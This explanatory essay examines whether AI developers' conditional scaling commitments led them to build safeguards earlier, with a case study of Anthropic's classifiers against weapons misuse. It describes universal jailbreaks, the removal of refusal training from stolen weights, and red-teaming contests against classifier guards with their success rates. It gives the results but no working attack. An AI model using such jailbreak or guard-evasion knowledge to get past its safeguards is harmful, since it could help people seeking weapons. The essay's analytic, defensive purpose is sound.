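# Whether Conditional Scaling Commitments Brought AI Safeguards Forward

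## What are conditional scaling commitments, and what were they meant to do?

A conditional scaling commitment, more commonly called an if-then commitment, is a promise that an AI developer makes about models it has not yet built. If a model turns out to have a specified dangerous ability, the developer will have specified protections in place before releasing it or, in stricter versions, before developing it any further. If the protections are not ready, the developer delays. "Scaling" here means making models more capable, through more computing power or better training methods. Since 2023 the leading AI companies have published such promises in documents known as frontier safety policies.

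The people who designed conditional scaling commitments, and the companies that adopted them, hoped among other things that having a commitment on record would lead a company to build its safeguards earlier than it otherwise would have.

### The if-then form

Holden Karnofsky worked on conditional scaling commitments in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. His 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, works through the example of a model that could stand in for a human expert on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such a weapon, and even fewer would want to. A model that could coach a novice through the work would make that knowledge available to anyone who asked.

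Karnofsky calls the "if" half of the example a tripwire. It is met when a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Karnofsky suggests in his notes that this person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise in the field, and that a "substantial" chance might be anything above 10 percent. Companies usually use the term "capability threshold" for the level of a dangerous ability at which their policy calls for stronger protections.

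The "then" half sets two conditions. The developer may deploy the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting the advice out of it, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy or keep such a model. Karnofsky added that in practice this probably means pausing development once there are signs that the tripwire is near.

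Safeguards are measures against misuse of a model, theft of it, and harm that the model might do by itself. The most familiar safeguard is training a model to refuse dangerous requests. It is weak because users find jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its refusals. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a domain. One defense against jailbreaks is a classifier guard, a separate model that reads what users send and what the main model replies, and blocks a defined class of harmful content whether or not the main model would have refused.

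These safeguards don't help if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The thief can run the model on other machines without the classifier guard, and can also undo its refusal training, which researchers had shown by 2024 to be cheap. This is why Karnofsky's example includes a storage condition. The same problem arises when developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Karnofsky saw a case for forbidding this once a model has passed the tripwire, but he left the question open because open models also bring large benefits.

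A developer also has to find out whether a model has reached the tripwire. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would give novices a model and a laboratory and see whether they managed to build a weapon. Developers therefore rely on evaluations, mostly easier tests such as questions on biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these is presumably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not be close to it. Karnofsky therefore recommended a buffer, with protections required once the tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near, before anyone has shown that the model has it.

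Part of the attraction was political. People who expect dangerous models very soon and people who doubt they will ever come can accept the same promise, since it requires little beyond testing until a model approaches the threshold. In 2024 Karnofsky thought that even the best models were probably not there yet.

### From proposal to pledge

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September 2023. In it, Anthropic (2023) thanked ARC Evals, the group that became METR, for "substantial advice and collaboration". METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published on 26 September, described what such a policy should contain. A good policy should state which observed abilities would make further scaling unsafe, which protections are needed, how the developer will test for early warning signs, whether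 it is prepared to pause, and how outsiders can check that it keeps its word.

Anthropic organised its policy around AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. ASL-3 would apply to a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate unaided. Before training such a model, Anthropic would harden its security until criminal and terrorist groups were unlikely to be able to steal the weights and states could do so only at significant expense. Before deploying it, the company would have leading experts try to extract dangerous help from the protected system, and would go ahead only if they failed. It would also use classifiers or similar tools to detect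 misuse automatically. Anthropic already ran a classifier over prompts and replies in 2023, so this part of the promise extended an existing kind of tool. The company promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models got ahead of these measures.

To avoid passing a threshold without noticing, Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more computing power. It also planned to set its warning tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach a threshold. It left the higher levels undefined but promised to define ASL-4 before training its first ASL-3 model.

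OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023. The company graded four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy) as low, medium, high or critical. It would deploy a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or below, and develop it further only if that risk was high or below. The rules also applied to forecasts, so if OpenAI expected a model to reach "high", it was to have its security ready by the time the model got there. In its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI credited METR with introducing the proposal it drew on.

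By the middle of 2024, Google DeepMind had published its Frontier Safety Framework, which set thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Karnofsky pointed out in the Carnegie Endowment primer that DeepMind, unlike the other two companies, had not yet tied particular protections to particular levels and would decide case by case. Its commitment therefore left the required protections largely unspecified, which matters for any claim that it brought a given protection forward. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares the three companies' documents and still shows considerable overlap. All three companies considered help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and all three planned to secure model weights and limit misuse as models neared a threshold.

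Governments then asked the rest of the industry to do the same. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the three companies that already had policies, along with others including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Each company would set its own risk thresholds, with advice from "trusted actors" such as its home government. The companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below their thresholds.

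### The claim that protections would come sooner

METR's first post already outlined the claim. METR argued that to write such a policy, a developer has to go beyond general caution and specify which abilities its present protections could not handle, what it would have to improve, and which improvements are most urgent. METR offered the policy as an addition to security work and safeguards research, not a replacement. The policy "commits an AI developer to succeed at these protective measures" if the developer wants to scale past a point that would otherwise be too dangerous.

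OpenAI wrote in 2023 that many of the protections needed at the "high" and "critical" levels "require adequate lead time to implement", with better security as its example. It therefore planned to invest in forecasting and in an internal "preparedness roadmap". In its April 2025 revision, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI went a little further by committing to start work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

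In his piece for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky centred his argument on the commitments' use as a roadmap. A company could forecast its models' abilities and plan backwards from the commitment. It might reason, "We expect AI models with the tripwire capabilities in N years", so the teams working on jailbreaks and weight security need enough people to be ready by then. As evidence that this was already happening, he quoted Anthropic's statement that its security, trust and safety, red-teaming and interpretability teams "have had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting ASL-3 in time. This is Anthropic's account of its own work, and hiring shows effort but not that any protection arrived sooner.

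When Anthropic announced a major revision of its policy on 24 February 2026, it listed "an internal forcing function" among its original hopes for the policy (Anthropic, 2026). A forcing function is a rule that gets a task done by blocking something people want, in this case launching models, until the task is done. Anthropic had hoped the policy would compel it to treat important safeguards as "requirements for launching (and training) new models", which would make their importance clear to a large and growing staff and speed up the work. In the same post, the company judged that this part of the plan had succeeded.

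The early proponents did expect the promise to bring work forward. Anthropic is not a neutral source on what it had hoped for, since it was looking back after two and a half years while explaining why it was changing course. But documents from 2023 support its account of what was intended. In its first policy, Anthropic described the ASL-3 measures as "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two and would take substantial effort, investment and planning to meet.

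They did not say by how much. "Faster progress", the phrase in Anthropic's post, implies a comparison with what the same company would have done without a commitment, which none of these documents describes. A company can meet every deadline in its policy even if it would have built the same safeguards on the same dates without the policy. The claim is true only if the safeguards were ready sooner because of the commitment.

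Proponents also had other aims, and evidence about those is easily mistaken for evidence about whether the commitments brought safeguards forward. Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top", in which rivals would adopt similar policies that would then become industry standards or inform laws. It also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments that the danger was real, and that governments would then help with protections beyond any one company's reach. METR wanted the policies to serve as practice for regulation based on evaluations. In 2026 Anthropic judged the results mixed, saying that rivals had adopted broadly similar frameworks and that governments in California, New York and the European Union had begun to require such documents, but that the thresholds had done little to create agreement about risk. A rival can publish a policy, or a legislature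 can require one, without anyone building a classifier or securing a model's weights. The aims overlap if companies compete on safeguards, which Karnofsky thought they might start to do if they could sell powerful models only with strong protections. A safeguard that a company built early to keep up with a rival would therefore count as evidence that the commitments brought safeguards forward.

### Voluntary, revisable, and with a way out

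In 2023 and 2024, only the companies that made these promises could enforce them. In its first post on them, METR, then called ARC Evals, wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. In what appears to be the original wording, it called the policies "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of catastrophe. It added some of its caution a month later, when it edited the post after readers worried that it was presenting the policies as a good substitute for regulation. Karnofsky also said that, in the long run, voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

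The companies could also rewrite the promises. Anthropic required its board to approve any change after consultation with a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and promised to publish each change before acting on it. OpenAI called its framework "a living document". Its internal Safety Advisory Group could make recommendations, but leadership made the decisions, and the board could reverse them.

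Many of the texts also had an escape clause, which set out when the developer could go ahead without the promised protections. The clauses were included because reckless companies would take the lead if only cautious ones slowed down. Under the wording METR suggested in its first post, a developer that found the risk from others' scaling unacceptably high, and had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation, might in some scenarios continue to scale. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe.

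The companies' commitments varied a good deal. In 2023 Anthropic foresaw "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. It also ruled out the excuse that rivals' models were already dangerous. Google DeepMind gave itself an alternative to stopping. If a model reached the warning level before the protections were ready, it would "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols".

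OpenAI added its clause to the 2025 revision, under the heading "Marginal risk". If another developer released a model with high or critical abilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements in that area. It would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

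An escape clause of this kind weakens the threat of delay, which a forcing function would seem to need. METR argued that a developer with such a clause would still have reason to put protective measures first, because otherwise it would have to say openly that it was going ahead with dangerous AI.

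## How could a promise about future models change what is built now?

A conditional scaling commitment does not require a new safeguard when it is published, because it applies to a model that does not yet exist. To bring a safeguard forward, it has to lead people at the company to start work, spend money or change their priorities well before a model reaches the threshold. Proponents have described four ways this could happen.

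### Four reasons to start early

A promise about future models can change current work most directly by creating fear of a delayed launch. Nick Joseph, then Anthropic's head of training, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2024 that the company's policy put its safety teams "under the same pressure as our product teams", because a model that reached ASL-3 could bring in no revenue or users until Anthropic could deploy it safely. He liked that the rule depended on results. A company can spend its whole safety budget without producing a working safeguard, but the rule delays the launch until the safeguard works. This gives people who care only about the launch a reason to want the safeguard finished.

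Anthropic also emphasized the threat of delay in public. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called the promise to pause or delay "perhaps the most notable aspect" of Anthropic's own policy. The threat only works if staff believe the company would carry it out. The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, questioned whether companies seeking profit would make their own product releases so much harder, and raised the worry that they might one day drop their policies.

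Fear of embarrassment can push a company to build safeguards even if nobody expects it to pause. Karnofsky says the hope in 2023 was that a company that had publicly tied a protection to safe development would try hard not to fall short of it. Peter Wildeford, who writes on AI policy, made a similar argument from the Paris AI summit of February 2025 in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. He wrote that a company that makes a voluntary promise knows governments and the public are watching, and that backsliding could bring outrage or regulation. He added that courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so a protection that much of the industry has adopted can become the legal standard for everyone. He also said that all of this depends on somebody paying attention.

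Publication has smaller effects too. Karnofsky recalled that after Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, staff who were considering a looser rule often heard the objection that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. This pressure does more to protect existing safeguards than to get new ones built.

A shared goal also lets one team demand work from another. Researchers can train a classifier guard by themselves, but production engineers have to install it and keep it fast and cheap to run. Other staff have to deal with customers whose harmless requests it blocks, and with the outside companies that also serve the model. These people have different managers and different views of what is dangerous, and most are busy with other work. Without a common goal, any of them can reasonably decline to help. If leadership has published the goal, the safety team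 can cite it and escalate a refusal. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, met regularly with the departments involved.

Looking back in 2026, Karnofsky thought most of the policy's force at Anthropic had come from everyone knowing that the company had publicly declared the goal and that its leaders supported it. Anything that endangered the goal therefore met resistance. He did not think the threat of a pause had made staff sacrifice their other aims, or wish that it had. He expected embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews to remain a strong incentive without the threat, though a weaker one than the prospect of having to stop training models.

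Karnofsky was well placed to judge, having advised Anthropic on the policy before joining the company in January 2025 to work on it. But he also led the 2026 revision, which removed the threat of delay, so the view that the threat had mattered little supports his own decision. In Karnofsky (2024), *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, he also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Joseph was describing how the rule ought to work, a year before Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections. Both accounts can be partly true, since leaders may have backed the goal so firmly because missing it could have blocked a launch. If Karnofsky is right, a published target with no threat behind it could have most of the same effect.

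The last mechanism is early hiring, and how early depends on how long a safeguard takes to build. If a security project takes eighteen months and the company expects to reach the threshold in two years, it has six months to begin. Joseph said that people and time, more than data or computing power, were the main limits on Anthropic's progress in building models. Safeguards also need people and time, and a company cannot make up for a late start by spending more in the final month. A commitment helps by specifying what the new staff will work on.

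A promise about future models can only change what is built now for protections the company can describe. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic compared the exercise to "building the airplane while flying it", since it would have to act on many provisions before it could specify others. Hiring has one advantage over more specialised work: a good security team remains useful even if the dangerous model never arrives.

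### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers shows when building a safeguard early is worth the money. Suppose a company can build a safeguard now or wait to see whether its next model crosses the threshold. Building the safeguard costs W = 9, in any unit of money, and the chance that the next model crosses the threshold is p = 0.3.

If the model crosses the threshold before the safeguard is ready, the company can keep its promise and delay the launch while it builds the safeguard, losing D = 180 in business. Or it can revise its policy, launch on schedule and build the safeguard afterwards, losing R in reputation with staff, customers and governments. It will choose the option with the smaller loss, min(D, R).

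A company that builds now pays 9 whatever happens. A company that waits pays nothing in the 70 percent of cases where the model stays below the threshold, and 9 + min(D, R) in the other 30 percent. Building now is therefore cheaper if 9 is less than 0.3 × (9 + min(D, R)). Rearranged, the condition is:

p × min(D, R) > (1 − p) × W = 0.7 × 9 = 6.3

The left side is the penalty the company can expect to avoid by starting early, and the right side is the money it can expect to waste on a safeguard it did not yet need.

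| Cheapest way out | Cost | Expected penalty at p = 0.3 | Does early work pay? | Chance of crossing above which early work pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the launch | 180 | 54 | Yes | about 5% |
| Revise the policy, R = 30 | 30 | 9 | Yes | about 23% |
| Revise the policy, R = 10 | 10 | 3 | No | about 47% |

Once revising its commitment costs a company less than delay, the cost of delay has no further effect. A company that can revise for 10 would wait whether delay costs 180 or 1,800. A very profitable model makes the threat of delay seem stronger, but it also gives the company more reason to avoid the delay. Even when revising is cheap, early work becomes worthwhile again once the chance of crossing the threshold reaches about 47 percent, but by then there may be too little time left to do it.

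The example assumes that revising only delays the safeguard. If the company could use the revision to drop the safeguard altogether, it would also save the 9. It would then be indifferent between building early and waiting at R = 30, and would wait at any lower R.

The example also leaves out every reason to build the safeguard other than the policy. Suppose having it ready when a model crosses the threshold would save the company 25 in lawsuits and lost customers. The expected saving is 0.3 × 25 = 7.5, which is more than 6.3, so the company would build early even without a commitment.

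Early work might also fail. If q is the chance that a safeguard started now will be ready in time, the condition becomes p × q × min(D, R) > 6.3. At R = 30, starting makes sense only if q is above 70 percent. If the safeguard cannot be ready in time, q is zero, and the company saves money by not starting, however large the penalty, because it will have to revise its policy anyway. A company that truly intends to wait is an exception, because starting early would shorten the delay even if the safeguard was not ready on time.

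In 2024, Wiblin listed as one objection to such policies that nobody had invented adequate safeguards for some abilities that might arrive soon. Karnofsky later concluded that a forcing function works best when its target is ambitious but achievable, and he did not think Anthropic's hardest targets were achievable.

### The ways out

The consequences of revising a policy depend on what people expect of it. In his December 2024 article, Karnofsky described conditional scaling commitments as a kind of "minimum viable product", a first attempt companies should try out and keep improving. He suggested that critics pay less attention to the lack of rigour and more to how often companies revised their frameworks. This is a sensible way to develop rules for a risk that nobody understands well. But it also lowers R, because people who expect frequent changes are less likely to punish a company for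 loosening its promise.

Anthropic seems to have found it hard to revise its commitments. Karnofsky began pushing for the 2026 revision in February 2025, a year before the company announced it, and he complained that many people saw any loosening as dishonourable. Google withdrew a different promise more easily. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a military project, it said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed that commitment in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Wildeford took this as a sign that companies can withdraw voluntary promises whenever they like, with few immediate repercussions.

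A company can also leave the threshold alone and narrow the safeguard. Anthropic's critics allege, in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, that the company quietly weakened its policy over time, for example by dropping a commitment to strong protection against insider threats at ASL-3. Narrowing of this kind would let a company keep the level's name and announce that it had met the standard. It would probably hurt the company's reputation less than dropping a promise, since few people compare one version of a policy with the next. A narrower safeguard is also cheaper to build, so the company may well finish it on time. Anyone checking whether a protection arrived early therefore has to compare it with the original description.

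The remaining way for a company to avoid its commitment is to judge that the model has not crossed the threshold. Companies run most of the tests themselves, and the tests are indirect. Joseph told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic had tested its Claude 3 models for help with biological weapons with multiple-choice questions and trials that compared people using Claude with people using a search engine. A high score does not settle whether the model has crossed the threshold, so the company has to use its judgement.

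A heavy penalty can backfire, because the more a finding of danger would hurt the company, the more reason it has to read an ambiguous result as reassuring. Karnofsky said he had felt this pressure at Anthropic, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. In the worked example, a lenient judgement with a penalty of 5 would replace min(D, R), and the expected penalty would fall to 1.5. Making delay or revision more damaging to the company would then not encourage early work.

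### Deadlines and the catalytic converter

Economists and historians have studied a similar problem in the American car industry. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 required carmakers to cut emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 90 percent by 1975, and those of nitrogen oxides by 90 percent by 1976, which was more than existing technology could achieve. The new Environmental Protection Agency could suspend the standards for a year if carmakers could not meet them, and Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the technical assessments and hearings it held between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether to do so. The full standards slipped to 1980 and 1981, and Congress loosened the one for nitrogen oxides. Even so, carmakers introduced catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, in 1975 to meet an interim standard. To measure the rules' effect, Lee, Veloso and Hounshell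 (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, counted 2,098 successful patent applications for emission controls between 1970 and 1998. Patenting rose in the early 1970s, declined from the middle of the decade, and rose again as Congress prepared and passed stricter rules in 1990. In both periods of new rules, it was linked to the estimated cost of compliance, even after they controlled for patenting in car technology generally. They concluded that strict rules had induced innovation, but acknowledged that patents are an imperfect measure, that the work may have displaced other research, and that the industry may already have developed the more advanced converter by the time Congress postponed the deadlines in 1977. A 2016 paper published by Equitable Growth, a research organisation, similarly concluded that carmakers would probably not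 have started without regulation, but that later innovation became self-sustaining.

The same companies faced a rule on car safety at the same time, which gives researchers a comparison. In 1970 the government ordered carmakers to fit new cars, from July 1973, with protection that worked without any action by the occupants, which in practice meant airbags. General Motors sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976 and then gave up on them. Airbags became standard equipment only from 1988, largely because customers had become willing to pay for safety. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, called the pair of rules nearly an ideal "natural experiment". They found that patenting followed much the same pattern in safety technology as in emission controls, rising in the 1970s and 1990s and falling in the 1980s. Someone looking only at patents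 could have concluded that both rules had worked equally well. This is a reason to look at the AI safeguards companies have in use, and not only at their research.

Researchers disagree about why the outcomes differed. In *Experiments in technology forcing* (2007), David Gerard and Lester Lave argue that the way a regulator implements a rule strongly affects whether the technology appears. According to Lee and colleagues, Gerard and Lave had earlier attributed the difference to how easily each agency could delay its rule. The EPA needed an act of Congress to grant any delay except, it seems, the one-year suspension. The car safety agency could delay its own standards, so carmakers had more to gain from fighting it. Lee and colleagues objected that this explanation gives too little weight to the technologies themselves, which needed different kinds of cooperation between carmakers and their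 suppliers. If Gerard and Lave are right, AI developers' commitments are weaker than either rule, since the company that has to meet the deadline can also change it.

### What would count as evidence

Nobody can observe what a company would have done without its commitment, so the evidence is indirect. The order of events is the easiest part to check. If a company was already well into building a safeguard when it made the promise, the promise did not start the work, though it may have sped it up. If the promise came first, that proves much less, because a company that sees dangerous models coming may write a policy and build a safeguard for the same reason, and would then have built the safeguard without the policy. The car rules are easier to interpret because Congress imposed them on companies that were fighting them.

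Dated plans and budgets would be better evidence, because they record what people were thinking when they made the decision. A request for more security staff that cites the ASL-3 deadline would be strong evidence, and so would a schedule that managers brought forward after a new forecast. Outsiders rarely see such documents, and the company chooses which ones to release. Managers also tend to cite whatever rule will get a request approved, even for projects they wanted anyway.

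Insiders know things that are never written down, such as which argument won in a meeting. Most have a financial or personal interest in the answer, and even an honest insider has to guess what would have happened under a different policy. Their testimony is most useful when it goes against their interest, such as when someone who helped design a policy reports that it pushed the company towards the wrong work.

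Comparing companies avoids relying on anyone's memory. If a developer with a detailed promise has a safeguard ready well before a similar developer with a vague one, the promise may be the reason. The main weakness is that companies choose whether to make detailed promises, and those that do were probably already more worried about the risk. Companies for the comparison have also become harder to find. Wildeford noted that by the Paris summit, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had all published the frameworks they had promised in Seoul. Rivals can also copy each other's safeguards, which would hide a real effect.

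Comparing risks within one company avoids some of these problems, because the same managers, money and culture lie behind its work on each risk. Its policy might cover biological weapons but not fraud. If protections against biological weapons advance much faster, the policy is a plausible cause. But companies write their policies around the risks they already consider gravest, and would probably have put more work into those anyway. The company may also have moved staff from fraud protections to biological weapons protections, which would widen the gap without increasing total effort. Lee and colleagues could not rule out this kind of shift in car research.

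The last kind of evidence comes from what happens after a company drops a promise. If work on the safeguard slows, the promise was probably keeping it going. If the safeguard survives, the promise may still have been needed to get it built, because maintaining a safeguard usually takes fewer resources than building it. Anthropic's 2026 revision offers a partial test of Karnofsky's view, since the company kept public goals but dropped the promise to delay until it met them. If he is right, work on those goals should continue at much the same pace. But governments had begun to require published frameworks by then, so steady progress could also result from the new laws.

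## Did Anthropic's policy produce its classifiers against weapons misuse?

Anthropic and Karnofsky both cite the classifier guards that block help with biological and chemical weapons as a success of the company's policy. Anthropic published a plan, a research paper and two reports on the way to deploying them, so outsiders can compare the dates of the work with the date of the promise.

| Date | Event | State of the classifiers |
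|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's first policy takes effect | An existing classifier flags harmful prompts and replies |
| May 2024 | Anthropic describes its plan for ASL-3 | Research on stronger classifiers is part of the plan |
| Later in 2024 | Invited testers attack a prototype | It holds up, but refuses about 44 percent of ordinary traffic |
| January 2025 | Anthropic's researchers publish the method | A cheaper version does well in automated tests |
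| From February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet launches, and Anthropic decides to protect its next top model in advance | Testers attack near-final guards before the next launch |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 launches under ASL-3 | In public use, for biological weapons only |
| December 2025 | Anthropic tries a redesigned system on live traffic | Far cheaper to run |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to delay | Anthropic reports continuing work on its ASL-3 safeguards |

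### What the promise asked for

In 2023 Anthropic promised to release an ASL-3 model only if the experts attacking it failed. When it announced the policy, Anthropic contrasted this with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming", which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Anthropic wanted world-class specialists to do the red-teaming and expected it to take at least many dozens of hours per subject. The subjects had to include cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

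In the policy, classifiers had a smaller role, as an extra layer behind the model's own refusals. Anthropic was already running one, so it did not get the idea from the policy. If the policy made a difference, it was in how hard the classifier had to be to bypass.

Anthropic's May 2024 progress report included classifiers in its plan for ASL-3. The company was expanding its research on classifiers, which it wanted to check users' prompts, the model's replies and whole conversations. It also wrote that the policy had helped it decide on staffing and project timelines, and that many teams' objectives in the preceding months came directly from the policy.

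Anthropic also had a forecast to plan against. After testing Claude 3 Opus, its teams informally estimated a roughly 30 percent chance that the model would pass at least one warning test for CBRN weapons if they spent three more months drawing out its abilities. Passing would not have shown that the model was dangerous, but it would have required Anthropic to pause until it had either the safeguards or a better test. A staff member cautioned that outsiders were reading too much confidence into the number, and explained that such estimates were meant to guide research priorities. Karnofsky had a similar use in mind when he described the commitments as a roadmap.

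### From a written list to a working guard

Anthropic's researchers published their method in January 2025 in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The method starts from a "constitution", a plain-English list of the kinds of content a guard should allow or block. For chemical weapons, the list allows content such as explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medicines, and blocks content such as help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Without the allowed kinds, the guard would refuse far too many innocent questions about chemistry.

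The team then used the list to produce training examples. A model without refusal training wrote questions for every category, followed by harmful and harmless answers. The researchers expanded the set by translating and rephrasing the examples and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and they had a model invent more attacks. They also added harmless conversations from contractors to teach the classifiers what ordinary use looks like. When a new threat appears, the team can edit the list and generate new examples.

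The system uses two guards, each a language model that the team retrained for this one job. The input guard reads the user's message. The output guard reads the reply as the main model writes it, and after every token (a word or part of a word) it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set limit, the system cuts the reply off. Users can therefore see replies as they are written.

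Training the output guard is awkward because each example has a single label for the whole text, while the guard has to classify unfinished text. For a reply of T tokens with label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the guard estimates p(y = 1 | tokens 1 to k) at each position k, and training reduces the sum of the errors between these estimates and y over all positions. But a harmful reply may open with several innocent sentences, and this method trains the guard to rate those as harmful too. Sharma and colleagues therefore gradually replaced the estimate at each position with the highest estimate so far during training. This matches how the guard is used, since the system cannot take back a decision to stop a reply.

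The researchers concentrated on universal jailbreaks because making such a weapon takes many steps, and a novice cannot tell whether the advice on any of them is right. They used a simple model to show how much partial protection could help. If an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, roughly the rate achieved by their most successful tester, the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 percent. Sharma and colleagues called the model illustrative. It overstates the protection because it treats the steps as independent and does not account for a patient attacker asking again.

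### How the guards held up

Anthropic had people try to jailbreak the prototype in a contest run through HackerOne, a company that hosts such contests. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten questions related to CBRN weapons, with a prize of up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. Sharma and colleagues estimated that the contestants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on the contestants' own reports of their hours, which may be too high.

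The contestants filed 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. The best contestant, across all their attempts, matched the unguarded model's detail on six questions. One report at first looked like a complete success, but it resulted from a fault in how engineers had connected the guard to the model.

This prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, so no company could have sold it. The team then built guards from a smaller model, gave them a constitution for chemical weapons, and tested them with automated attacks, including types absent from the training examples. Of these attacks, 86 percent succeeded against a model with refusal training alone, and fewer than 5 percent succeeded when the guards were added. The new guards raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and by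 more on chemistry questions, and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. This version was usable, but it had faced only automated attacks, because the thousands of hours of human testing had been done on the prototype.

Anthropic then invited the public to try to get past its safeguards. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that 339 people succeeded on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, and four of them went on to succeed on all eight. They needed an estimated 50 hours each on average, and none needed fewer than 33. Anthropic also argued that jailbroken answers contain less detail than an unguarded model would give. Its evidence for this is weaker, because the contestants moved on as soon as an answer passed and had no reason to improve it. On one of the eight questions, their answers scored slightly higher than the unguarded model's.

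Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* credits contestants with one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers. The count is therefore none, one or four, depending on the contest and the definition of success. All three counts are consistent with the classifiers having made a universal jailbreak hard, but not impossible, to find.

### Launching Claude Opus 4 as a precaution

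Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, was far enough below the CBRN threshold to launch under the weaker ASL-2 protections. But it did better than earlier models on some tests related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected its successors to approach or cross the threshold soon. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that, after that launch, the company decided to put stronger protections on its next top model whether or not it had found them necessary. It wanted the protections ready before they were required, and it expected them to need several rounds of improvement.

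Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards on 22 May 2025. The model had clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold, which it defined as significantly helping people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It called the safeguards precautionary and said it might remove them if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

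Anthropic's own rule, though, effectively required the precaution. Anthropic explained in its announcement that it had to apply the higher standard to any model it had not yet found to be sufficiently far below the threshold, and said it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. The company could have kept testing before the launch, but it could not have launched the model under ASL-2 while the question was open.

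The classifiers Anthropic deployed were smaller than the ones the public had attacked and were meant to raise fewer false alarms, so Anthropic warned that the earlier results might not carry over. But in its tests, a near-final version blocked 99.7 percent of about 10,000 attempts that combined known jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology questions. It also blocked 98.3 percent of a set of successful attacks from an earlier contest, compared with 93.1 percent for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming.

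Testers still found a small number of jailbreaks that might have worked in practice, and Anthropic said it had effective remedies for all of them. To counter a new attack, it generated many variations of the attack and retrained the classifiers on them. This took less than an hour, plus another hour or two for testing and sometimes days for installation. In a trial on old contest data, the method cut the success rate of later attacks from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. It also raised the false alarm rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 percent, which mainly affects legitimate scientists.

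Whether the launch met the original promise depends on how one reads the standard. A new version of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 14 May, eight days before the launch, required the company to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model's dangerous ability. Anthropic took this to mean identifying the most likely paths by which AI could help someone acquire such a weapon, and putting significant obstacles in them. It considered and rejected stricter readings, such as protection against every possible path, as out of proportion to their benefits.

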